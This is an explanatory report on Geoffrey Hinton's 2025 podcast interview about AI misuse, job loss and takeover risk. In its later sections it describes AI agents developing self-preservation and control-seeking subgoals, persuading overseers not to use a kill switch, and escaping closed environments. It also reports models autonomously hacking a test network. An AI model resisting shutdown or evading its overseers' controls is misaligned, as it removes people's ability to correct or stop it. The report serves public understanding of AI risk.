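# Geoffrey Hinton's June 2025 interview on The Diary of a CEO: AI misuse, takeover and job loss

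## What was the interview, and who heard it?

On 16 June 2025 Steven Bartlett, a British entrepreneur, released a 90-minute interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on his podcast, The Diary of a CEO. Hinton, then 77, had spent about fifty years working on the kind of program that now underlies almost all AI. He told Bartlett that his main mission was now to warn people how dangerous AI could be. He described ways people could misuse AI and put the chance that it wipes people out at 10 to 20%. He also expected it to cause large job losses, and recommended training as a plumber for that reason.

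### Hinton and neural networks

Hinton was born in London and did his best-known work at the University of Toronto. In 2012, he and two graduate students there built a neural network that could identify objects in pictures, as Fortune (2024) recounts. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, later chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The other, Alex Krizhevsky, gave the network its name, AlexNet. The three formed a small company and auctioned it to Google for $44 million. Hinton worked at Google from 2013 to 2023 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He told Bartlett that he had sold himself to a big company because he wanted several million dollars to keep his son, who has learning difficulties, secure. He had tried an online course first, but "there was no money in that".

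A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and responds more strongly when the total is higher. Hinton describes this as voting, where a little learning has happened when one unit gives 2.5 votes for switching another on instead of 2.4. During training, the network makes a guess, and a procedure works out whether raising or lowering each weight would have improved it, then shifts all the weights slightly in the better direction. After many rounds, the weights hold what the network has learned, such as how to recognise a dog, without anyone having written a rule for it.

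A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT guesses the next word. Hinton's example is about brains but also applies to language models. A listener learns almost nothing from "fish and chips", because the last word is expected, but learns a good deal from "fish and cucumber".

Weights are numbers, so engineers can copy them. Two copies of one network can read different parts of the internet and then average their weights, so that each gains what the other learned. People have to share what they learn through sentences, which Hinton estimates carry perhaps 10 bits a second, compared with trillions for the machines. He realized how important this was late in his time at Google, while looking for ways to run language models on hardware that used less energy. Around the same time, a Google system called PaLM explained why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a test of real understanding.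 He dates his alarm to that "eureka month or two".

### The programme and its audience

Bartlett, also an investor on the BBC series Dragons' Den, started the podcast in 2017 as a show about business. Each episode is one long filmed conversation, and at the end Bartlett reads out a question left by the previous guest. According to the notes to The Colin & Samir Show's *How Diary of a CEO became YouTube's #1 Show*, his team shows episodes to thousands of viewers before release, tracks their eye movements and uses the data to edit them.

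Spotify (2025) ranked the programme second among podcasts worldwide that year, behind The Joe Rogan Experience. The best dated figures for this episode come from a mirror of its YouTube page (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025), stored on 27 August 2025. It shows 9.21 million views and 208,303 likes after ten weeks, on a channel with 12 million subscribers. Podex's *Godfather of AI*, a machine-made digest, gives a later count of 12.0 million views, from May 2026, but the digest contains serious errors, so this count is best treated as only plausible. Neither count includes people who listened on audio apps, and a view doesn't show that someone watched the full hour and a half. Bartlett told Hinton that politicians, company founders and "some royal people" had spoken to him about the show.

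### What they talked about, in order

The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript of the whole conversation. After some history, Bartlett asks about the biggest safety concerns, and Hinton distinguishes two kinds of risk. He says most of the risks, including all the short-term ones, come from people misusing AI. The other kind is that AI becomes much smarter than people and decides it does not need them. His estimate of 10 to 20% is for this second kind, and he calls it "just gut".

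He then describes five forms of misuse: cyberattacks, new viruses, corrupting elections, social media feeds that create echo chambers, and weapons that decide on their own whom to kill. According to the chapter marks, this takes about sixteen minutes, including a digression on regulation. He spends roughly ten minutes on AI takeover, scattered across the programme.

Hinton turns to joblessness at around the fortieth minute. He expects AI to replace people in what he calls mundane intellectual labour, meaning routine office and desk work. He says paralegals will not be needed for very long. He treats healthcare as an exception, because people would use more of it if doctors became more efficient. He guesses that superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than people and better than them at almost everything, will arrive in 10 to 20 years, but says it could take 50.

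The transcript's speaker labels are unreliable where Bartlett plays a clip of Elon Musk answering a question about career advice. Parts of Musk's answer appear under Hinton's name. Musk, not Hinton, made the remarks about needing "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated and about the blood, sweat and tears spent building companies. Just before the clip, Hinton calls plumbing a good bet because machines will take a long time to match people at physical manipulation.

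Hinton then talks for about ten minutes about machine minds. He believes that current chatbots which handle images as well as text already have subjective experiences, though he concedes that very few people agree. He imagines one with a camera and a robot arm. It points correctly at an object until someone puts a prism in front of the lens, and then it points to the wrong place. When it learns about the prism, it says that the object is really straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of seeing it elsewhere. Hinton thinks people use the phrase in the same way, to describe what the world would have to be like for their senses to be accurate. The main objection is that a program trained on human writing could produce the same sentence without feeling anything. Hinton would reply that this objection relies on an "inner theatre" that does not exist, so the example will mostly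 persuade people who already share his account of the mind. He is more guarded about consciousness, and says he is "ambivalent" about whether machines now have it in the way people do.

In the last part, Hinton explains why he left Google, talks about his family, and says he wishes he had spent more time with his wife, who died of cancer, and with his children when they were small. The previous guest's question is about the biggest threat to human happiness, and Hinton answers that it is joblessness. This is the one outcome in the interview that he calls "definitely more probable than not".

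### Title, description and trailer

The producers called the episode "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!", but Hinton does not say that anywhere in the interview. He does think people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of them, but nobody has built one yet. In his closing message he says there is "still a chance" of developing AI that will not want to take over. When Bartlett asks whether he is hopeful, Hinton says he is agnostic. He thinks "people are toast" on gloomy days and that they will find a way on cheerful ones.

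The episode has also appeared under a second title, "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!" This title is in an April 2026 copy of Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI* and on Podex a month later, which suggests that the title changed on YouTube after release. The change was perhaps not a lasting one, since a November 2026 copy of Summify's *Godfather of AI* has the second title in its web address but the original at the top of the page. The podcast feed kept the original throughout.

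The second title picks up a line from the producers' description, which The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) preserves along with the chapter marks. In it, they promise to tell listeners how speaking out got Hinton "SILENCED". His own account is much milder. He says Google encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, and told him he could do whatever he liked on it. He held back because he felt an employee should not say things that damage the company: "You kind of censor yourself." Nobody imposed this constraint on him, but it was real, and a listener might reasonably worry about how many researchers still inside the companies feel it. In the month his departure became public, Fortune (2023) had already quoted him as saying that Google was behaving as responsibly as one could expect under capitalism.

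The producers also wrote that Hinton "breaks his silence", although by June 2025 he had been giving public warnings for two years and had discussed the greatest risks of AI in his Nobel Week interview, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). They changed his gut estimate of 10 to 20% to "a real 20% chance" of human extinction. They also advertised "deep REGRET" over helping to create AI, but Hinton expresses something closer to sadness. He says the dangers take the edge off his life's work, but he does not feel particularly guilty, since forty years ago no one expected the technology to move this fast.

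The trailer, two minutes of clips that open the video, most distorts Hinton's reasons for leaving Google. In it, he says he left so that he could talk freely at a conference. In the full conversation, he first says the main reason was that he was 75 and "wanted to retire". He was finding it harder to program and making more mistakes. He mentions the conference, organised by MIT Technology Review, second, and it affected only exactly when he left. The shorter story was already common in the press. Fortune had written in 2024 that he retired to free himself from corporate constraints on his warnings, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* goes straight from his leaving Google to his campaign.

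The plumbing exchange at the start of the trailer is also spliced together. Bartlett's question about careers in a world of superintelligence comes from the middle of the interview. Hinton's reply, "Train to be a plumber", comes from the last minutes, when Bartlett asked what Hinton would tell his children if they had no money. The trailer also includes Hinton's opinion that Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, but omits his admission that he has "no inside information about that".

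People who read summaries of the interview got yet another version of it. Video Highlight's summary, like the trailer, opens with plumbing. It also reports that cyberattacks rose by 12,200%, apparently because automatic captions ran together Hinton's "factor of 12" and "1,200%". Podex's summary begins with a quotation about timelines that Hinton never says in the interview. It also says he recommended original creative work as a safe career, although he told Bartlett that AI will be "much more creative than us". Its six takeaways are mostly about careers and company incentives, and they leave out viruses and autonomous weapons. They also leave out his exception for healthcare, which makes his jobs forecast look more sweeping than it was.

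### How hard Bartlett pressed

Six months before the Hinton episode, the programme was criticised for not challenging guests' claims. BBC World Service journalists reviewed 23 health-related episodes from April to November 2024 for *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast*, published that December. With four medical experts, they checked the 15 episodes that contained potentially harmful claims and counted an average of 14 such claims in each. One guest promoted a ketogenic diet as a treatment for cancer and compared modern cancer care to medieval cures, and Bartlett did not react. Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it offers guests "freedom of expression" and researches them thoroughly, and that the BBC had reviewed only a small share of nearly 400 episodes. The point about the sample is fair, since the average of 14 applies only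 to the episodes with potentially harmful claims, but the reply does not address the complaint that Bartlett let those claims pass.

Hinton is a different sort of guest, speaking about a field he helped create, and Bartlett challenged him in places. He asked how Hinton could have failed to foresee the danger. He argued that strict regulation would drive founders and investors abroad, and he gave the standard reply to fears of job loss, that new technology creates new work. When Hinton said he had wanted to speak freely, Bartlett asked whether he couldn't have done so at Google. Hinton responded with the account of self-censorship that the description contradicts.

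Bartlett was much less curious about evidence. He asked Hinton to bet on a probability of extinction but never asked how Hinton had arrived at 10 to 20%. Hinton suggested that Musk's team might be collecting US government data partly to corrupt elections, and said he had "no reason other than common sense" for thinking so. Bartlett asked how that would work and moved on. He also added hearsay, including a billionaire friend's story about the private views of the head of an AI company, whom Bartlett would not name. When Hinton said that cyberattacks had grown twelvefold in a year, probably because of language models, Bartlett asked only what phishing is.

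## How did Hinton say people would misuse AI, and what has happened since?

### Cyberattacks

Hinton told Bartlett that cyberattacks rose between 2023 and 2024 "by about a factor of 12, 1,200%". The two numbers don't quite match, since a 1,200% rise multiplies the original amount by 13. More importantly, in his Nobel Week interview six months earlier (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), he gave the same percentage for phishing alone, and for 2023. Phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money, is only one kind of cyberattack.

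Hinton's number probably comes from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing. SlashNext (2023) reported a 1,265% increase in malicious phishing emails from the last quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out. Hinton named no source in either interview, but the percentage, subject and year all fit. SlashNext's chief executive said the timing was "not a coincidence", but timing alone can't show that language models caused the rise.

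Broader counts show no such rise. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, reported more than 4.7 million attacks for 2022 in its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022*. It counted almost five million in 2023, and APWG (2026) counted 3.76 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. These are counts of phishing websites, so they would miss a surge in emails that all led to the same sites. APWG also suspects that part of the fall in 2024 occurred because email providers had made phishing harder to report. But phishing complaints to the FBI also fell, from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024 and 191,561 in 2025, according to the security company SOCRadar. Both series are very hard to reconcile with a twelvefold rise in all cyberattacks.

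The FBI's complaint centre, IC3 (2026), recorded losses of $20.9 billion from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time that year. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all the losses. The true share is probably higher, because many victims can't tell that a scammer used AI. Bartlett told Hinton about a scam advert that used an AI clone of Bartlett's voice and mannerisms to promote a cryptocurrency scheme on Meta's platforms. Each time Meta removed a copy, another appeared.

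Hinton also passed on a forecast, from "some people who know a lot", that by 2030 AI may create kinds of cyberattack that no person ever thought of. The best evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier, easier test, but it planted none in Zero Energy, and experts reviewed the network's security design.

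OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its test networks.

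The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in public versions. No security team was watching the network, so the test can't show whether the models would escape detection in a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.

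Whether the forecast has already come true depends on what counts as a new kind of attack. OpenAI places a model in its top risk category, "Critical", if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models. By this standard, the forecast came true in 2026. If the forecast instead means a category of attack that no security researcher had imagined, AISI has not reported one.

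Real attackers are still using old methods, but faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use inexpensive AI agents to search exhaustively for weak points. The agency says none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that good basic security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. It also says the agents are easy to detect, but warns that this may change. This resembles a more modest point Hinton made just before the forecast, that AI is patient enough to search 100 million lines of code for known ways in.

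Hinton has changed his own habits because of this threat. He splits his children's money between three Canadian banks because he thinks that if an attack destroyed one, the others would quickly become very careful. He also backs up his laptop to a separate drive.

### Engineered viruses

Hinton's second fear is that one person with a grudge could make a deadly virus. He told Bartlett that people can "now" create new viruses relatively cheaply using AI, without being very skilled molecular biologists, and that a small cult with a few million dollars might design a whole set of them. In Stockholm six months earlier he had said only that this would "soon" be relatively easy. He worries less about governments, because they would fear retaliation and the virus spreading to their own people. A lone attacker who wants to destroy the world has neither reason to hold back. (He also thinks a superintelligence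 that wanted to get rid of people would probably use a virus.)

The argument is that AI can design viruses and that an unskilled person can then make them. The first claim has some support. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, reported that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the model's training data. They were also experts with a well-equipped laboratory, so their result does not show what an amateur could do.

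The best test of the second claim took place the same summer as the interview. The research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either leading AI models or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported that 5.2% of those with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the uncertainty around that estimate ranged from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling.

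AI seems to help much more with planning. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those written with only the internet. But someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work, and most of Active Site's participants failed at that, which is the main reason to doubt Hinton's "now". Both studies used models that are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the models of late 2026.

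The developers had begun to treat the danger as real by the time Hinton spoke. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological risk, the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known threats, and gave GPT-5 the same rating in August. Both companies called these decisions precautions and did not claim to have shown that a beginner could succeed. The decisions therefore fit Hinton's suggestion that AI could "soon" give beginners this ability better than his suggestion that it can do so "now".

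Such protections work only while the company controls the model. In the Nobel interview, Hinton called it "crazy" to release the weights of large models, because anyone can then train them further for a harmful purpose. Research by AISI in October 2026 gives this worry some support. It found that developers of protein models with public weights had made them safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but that further training could potentially undo this.

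### Elections

In the Nobel interview, Hinton's concern about elections was fake videos, but with Bartlett he talked about personal data. He argued that somebody who wanted to corrupt an election would collect as much information as possible about every voter. An AI could then use it to write messages that each person would find very convincing, "telling them not to vote, for example".

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

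AI persuasion is less effective when it has to be subtle. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, a chatbot subtly argued against the user's view of it. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21. One point could still decide a close election if it held across millions of voters. But the larger effect requires people to sit through a political argument, which a campaign can't easily make them do.

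Hinton's argument also depends on personal data making messages more convincing, and studies disagree on whether it does. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the debates where there was a difference. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. However, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), a much larger study by AISI and academic partners covering about 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues, found that personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade and instructing it to fill its answers with facts and evidence had much larger effects,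 but the most persuasive versions also made more false claims.

The larger study is the better guide to average effects, so Hinton probably puts too much weight on personal data. But these experiments measured changes of opinion and did not test his own example, persuading people to stay at home. Personal data might matter most there for choosing whom to contact.

This argument made Hinton suspicious of Elon Musk's team, which was then gaining access to US government records. He based his suspicion only on common sense, and thought the team might also want the records to train a large model. President Trump set up Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025, officially to modernise federal technology and make the government more efficient. Ten days before the interview came out, the Supreme Court allowed DOGE staff to see Social Security records while a lawsuit over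 their access continued.

In January 2026, the Justice Department admitted in that lawsuit that a political group had asked two DOGE members at the Social Security Administration to analyse voter rolls in March 2025. The group's stated aim was to find evidence of fraud and overturn election results in certain states, and one of the two members signed an agreement with it. The agency said it had found no evidence that its data reached the group, but it referred the matter for investigation. The department also admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, which fits Hinton's complaint that they had weakened security controls. The admissions give Hinton's suspicion a little more support because they show that a member of the team agreed to help with a partisan election project, though they don't show that Musk wanted the records to influence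 voters. Hinton could not have known about the agreement when he spoke.

### Echo chambers and the profit motive

Unlike the others, the fourth threat doesn't require anyone to intend harm. YouTube and Facebook earn money from advertisements, so they show people whatever will keep them clicking. Hinton says people love to be indignant, and that they click on more and more extreme things that confirm what they already believe. He said he himself would immediately click on a video of Trump doing something crazy. Three quarters of the stories in his news feed are about AI, and he can't tell whether the whole world is talking about it or his feed is just showing him those stories.

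Piccardi and colleagues tested part of this chain on X during the 2024 US election campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). They gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that used a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. For ten days, it moved such posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Those who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare this to the change in American attitudes over roughly three years.

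This is good evidence that the order of posts affects how people feel about their opponents, at least in the short term, but weaker evidence that companies' algorithms have divided the country. In an earlier experiment, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 election, and political polarisation did not measurably change. Hostile posts can do harm even if the algorithm isn't the main reason people see them.

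Hinton traces the problem to a legal duty, saying companies do whatever makes more profit because "they're legally obliged to do that". This overstates American law. In 2014 the Supreme Court said in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. Courts also rarely overrule directors' business decisions, so a board can spend money on safety and defend it as good for the company in the long run. Hinton's claim does have some support in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), where a Delaware court held that the directors of Craigslist could not openly reject the goal of increasing the company's value for its shareholders. Some corporate lawyers take this to mean that shareholders must ultimately come first, while others see it as a narrow ruling about unusual facts.

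The claim fits some leading AI companies especially badly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Both still compete for customers and investors, which can push them towards profit even if no law requires it.

Hinton wants highly regulated capitalism, with rules that let companies seek profit only in ways that are good for people in general. This remedy would make sense with or without the legal duty. He thinks Google Search needed no such rules because Google made money by helping people find information, but YouTube needs them because showing people ever more extreme material also makes money. When Bartlett asked who would decide what hurts society, Hinton said that was the job of politicians, then added that it was "not so good" if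 the companies owned the politicians. He agreed that regulation could put a country at a disadvantage against China, but said that competing by doing a lot of harm to one's own society was probably not worth it. The weakest part of his proposal is that it includes no way to keep companies from influencing the rules.

### Autonomous weapons

Hinton told Bartlett, who had assumed the risk was malfunction, that lethal autonomous weapons are dangerous even if they do exactly what their makers want. When a powerful country invades a weaker one, its soldiers die and their families protest, as Americans did during the Vietnam War. If it loses only robots, he said, there will be much less protest, so big countries will invade small ones more often.

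The first part of this argument has some support. In survey experiments published in 2015, the political scientists James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support military force when it involved drones. But supporting force in a survey is very different from deciding to invade, and cheap weapons can also help the defender. Ukraine has relied heavily on inexpensive drones to resist a much larger invader. As a warning, Hinton told Bartlett that a friend's drone, which cost less than £200, had followed him through the woods from two metres behind, but small countries could also afford weapons at that price.

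He also complained that European AI rules exclude military uses. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act does exempt systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, though a system that also has civilian uses must still follow the rules for those. Hinton took the exemption as a sign that governments will impose rules on others but not on themselves. That goes too far, since the Act also restricts public authorities, including how police use live facial recognition. The exemption exists partly because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states.

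Rules for the weapons themselves would therefore have to come from national governments or an international agreement. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Hinton had predicted this sort of reluctance when he told Bartlett that no country that sells weapons would want to stop developing AI for them.

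## What does the 10 to 20% estimate mean, and does the argument for it hold?

"I often say 10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out", Hinton says in The Singju Post's transcript, and he adds that this is "just gut". Bartlett had asked him to bet on which of two colleagues was right about AI takeover. Yann LeCun, who once worked in Hinton's laboratory and later became chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks people will stay in control because they will build AI to be obedient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is confident that superintelligence would kill everyone. Hinton said that the optimists put the chance below 1% and that Yudkowsky is certain, and he called both positions extreme.

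Hinton gave only reasons for hope. He said that people still make AI, that they are "pretty ingenious", and that enough research might show them how to build systems that never want to harm them. These reasons explain why his estimate isn't higher, but he never explained why it isn't as low as 3%, or what period it covers.

The estimate is also for extinction, which is different from AI takeover because AI could take control and leave people alive, at least for a time. Hinton told Bartlett that AI "would need people for a while to run the power stations". The producers were therefore right to describe the estimate as a chance of extinction, but their "real 20% chance" gave only the top of his range.

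### Where the figure came from

In 2023 Hinton would say only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. In a June 2024 question session with METR, a research group that tests AI models, he said he thought the existential threat was above 50%, but didn't give that figure because other people thought the threat was lower. Allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew, he arrived at "sort of 10 to 20%".

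Deferring like this is reasonable, since disagreement from well-informed colleagues is a reason to doubt one's own judgement. But it means Hinton's public estimate partly reflects what his acquaintances think. He didn't mention the higher number to Bartlett, and it is unclear whether he still believed it by then. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for the chance of extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control, within 100 years. The median was only 5%, so Hinton's range includes the mean but is well above the typical respondent's estimate.

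In December 2024, Hinton told BBC Radio 4 that the risk of human extinction from AI was 10 to 20% within 30 years. Macao News (2024) reported this as an increase from 10%, although he had given METR the same range six months earlier. In an April 2025 interview with CBS, he used the range for a different event, which TechSpot reported as AI eventually taking control. If he meant both figures exactly, takeover would almost always have to end in extinction. He probably uses the range loosely to mean the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong.

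The missing time limit matters when people compare his figure with others. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That sounds like Hinton's number but implies a higher risk per decade, since Hinton's BBC estimate comes to roughly 3.5 to 7% per decade if spread evenly over 30 years.

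Hinton's recent estimates are vaguer. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that he told Australia's ABC Radio that all such estimates are based on instinct, and that the honest range is well above 1% and well below 99%. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that he told Channel 4 News in November 2026 that there was a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate people.

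### Why he expects AI to overtake people

Hinton's argument starts with how copies of a network can pool what they learn by averaging their weights. A thousand copies can do this as well as two, as long as they keep sharing their weight changes. MIT Sloan quotes an earlier version of the point: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits. At Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for speech, a person would need about 50,000 years to say them all.

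That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because much of what the copies exchange is redundant. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin et al., 2017) reduced the size of these exchanges by a factor of 270 to 600 without making the trained networks less accurate. But a person would still need between 85 and 190 years to speak the compressed message.

A more serious limitation is that networks learn much less from each example. A teenager has heard perhaps 100 million words, while leading language models train on trillions. Sharing weights partly makes up for this, but it happens mainly during training, and a chatbot doesn't normally change its weights after each conversation. The argument shows convincingly why one network can know more than any person, but it doesn't show that the network would be better at almost everything.

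Hinton tries to close this gap with an argument about compression. He says GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, compared with a brain's 100 trillion, yet held thousands of times more knowledge than a person. He argues that to fit it all in, GPT-4 had to store what different things have in common. He once asked it why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and its answer was that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. He expects AI to find many such analogies that people have missed, and to be more creative as a result.

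He also raised an objection to his own argument, that training on human data might keep AI from becoming much smarter than humans. Such a limit now looks less likely, at least in mathematics, where AI has proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades. Surpassing humans may be harder in fields where answers are more difficult to check.

Hinton gave Bartlett an estimate of 10 to 20 years for superintelligence, but he has given shorter ones for lower thresholds. Fortune reported in April 2025 that he predicted AI with humanlike abilities could arrive within ten years. That August, according to Worth, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that systems might surpass people in most domains in five to ten years. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was telling the Guardian that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien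 beings" they were creating. He was describing the time left to prepare, not predicting when superintelligence would arrive, but the remark suggests he feels much less time remains.

### Could people stop it?

Hinton thinks people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of them. He said anyone who wants to know what life is like when you aren't the most intelligent species should "ask a chicken". He saw little point in speculating about how a superintelligence would get rid of people, since there would be so many ways to do it.

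Hinton makes the same point with a tiger cub, using strength in place of intelligence. The cub is cuddly, but once it grows up it could kill its owner in seconds. A stronger lead won't help much, so the owner has to be sure that the adult tiger will never want to kill anyone. Hinton thinks the same is true of AI, which is why he has little faith in off switches. In September 2026, when a US senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI, Hinton told CNN that a "kill switch" would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). A very persuasive AI could, for example, talk the people in charge out of using the switch.

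Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this part of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They say a system's danger comes from its power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that people decide how much power to give it. They recommend familiar protections, such as restricting what a system can access, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. They also expect businesses to adopt AI slowly in risky settings, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

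They are right that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory. The best chess player will lose to a decent amateur if she starts with only her king. But their argument depends on people continuing to withhold power from AI agents, and companies have strong commercial reasons to give them more. In 2026, several agents also got out of environments their developers had meant to be closed. Engineers can learn from failures like those, but Hinton doubts they could learn from a takeover, because "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

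### Would it want to?

If people can't restrain a superintelligence, their safety depends on its motives. Hinton told the Ai4 conference that any smart AI agent will develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to gain more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He doesn't assume that AI would hate people or naturally crave power, since both subgoals help with almost any task. For example, a system that is switched off can't finish its work.

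*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton gave The Atlantic in September 2026. Someone tells an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI decides to get rid of people, while a really smart one realises that the instruction was meant to give people a better world. This is only partly reassuring, since a system can understand what people intended without caring about it.

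In the interview, Hinton said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The mother can't bear the sound of crying, so the baby gets its way. Bartlett objected that not all mothers are like that, and Hinton agreed that bad things happen when they aren't. The example shows that such control is possible, but evolution had a very long time to produce it, and engineers have no equivalent method.

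Hinton's other example is a company whose dim chief executive, probably the son of the last one, has a brilliant assistant. The executive makes suggestions, she makes everything work, and he feels in charge. In the bad version, she wonders why the company needs him. Even the good version is uncomfortable, because he has authority only as long as she is happy to go along with it. If he could not take back control when she stopped, the good version would in effect already be an AI takeover, though a pleasant one.

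LeCun disagrees with Hinton about AI's motives. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate, which people have because they evolved as social animals. LeCun wants engineers to build AI that can act only to complete the objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. Hinton's argument about subgoals answers the first point well, because subgoals need no evolved instinct. LeCun's design could work, but today's language models are built differently. They acquire their behaviour through training and can break the rules their developers set, so his confidence offers little reassurance about the systems companies are selling now.

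Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think Hinton's estimate is much too low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that training rewards behaviour without determining what goals a system ends up with. Evolution, for example, rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, but people came to like sweetness itself and invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI's odd preferences might likewise become visible only when it was powerful enough to act on them. Critics usually reply that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a model and retrain it many times. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods that work on weak systems may fail on one strong enough to escape correction. No experiment can settle that in advance, which is a reason to doubt both their near certainty and LeCun's.

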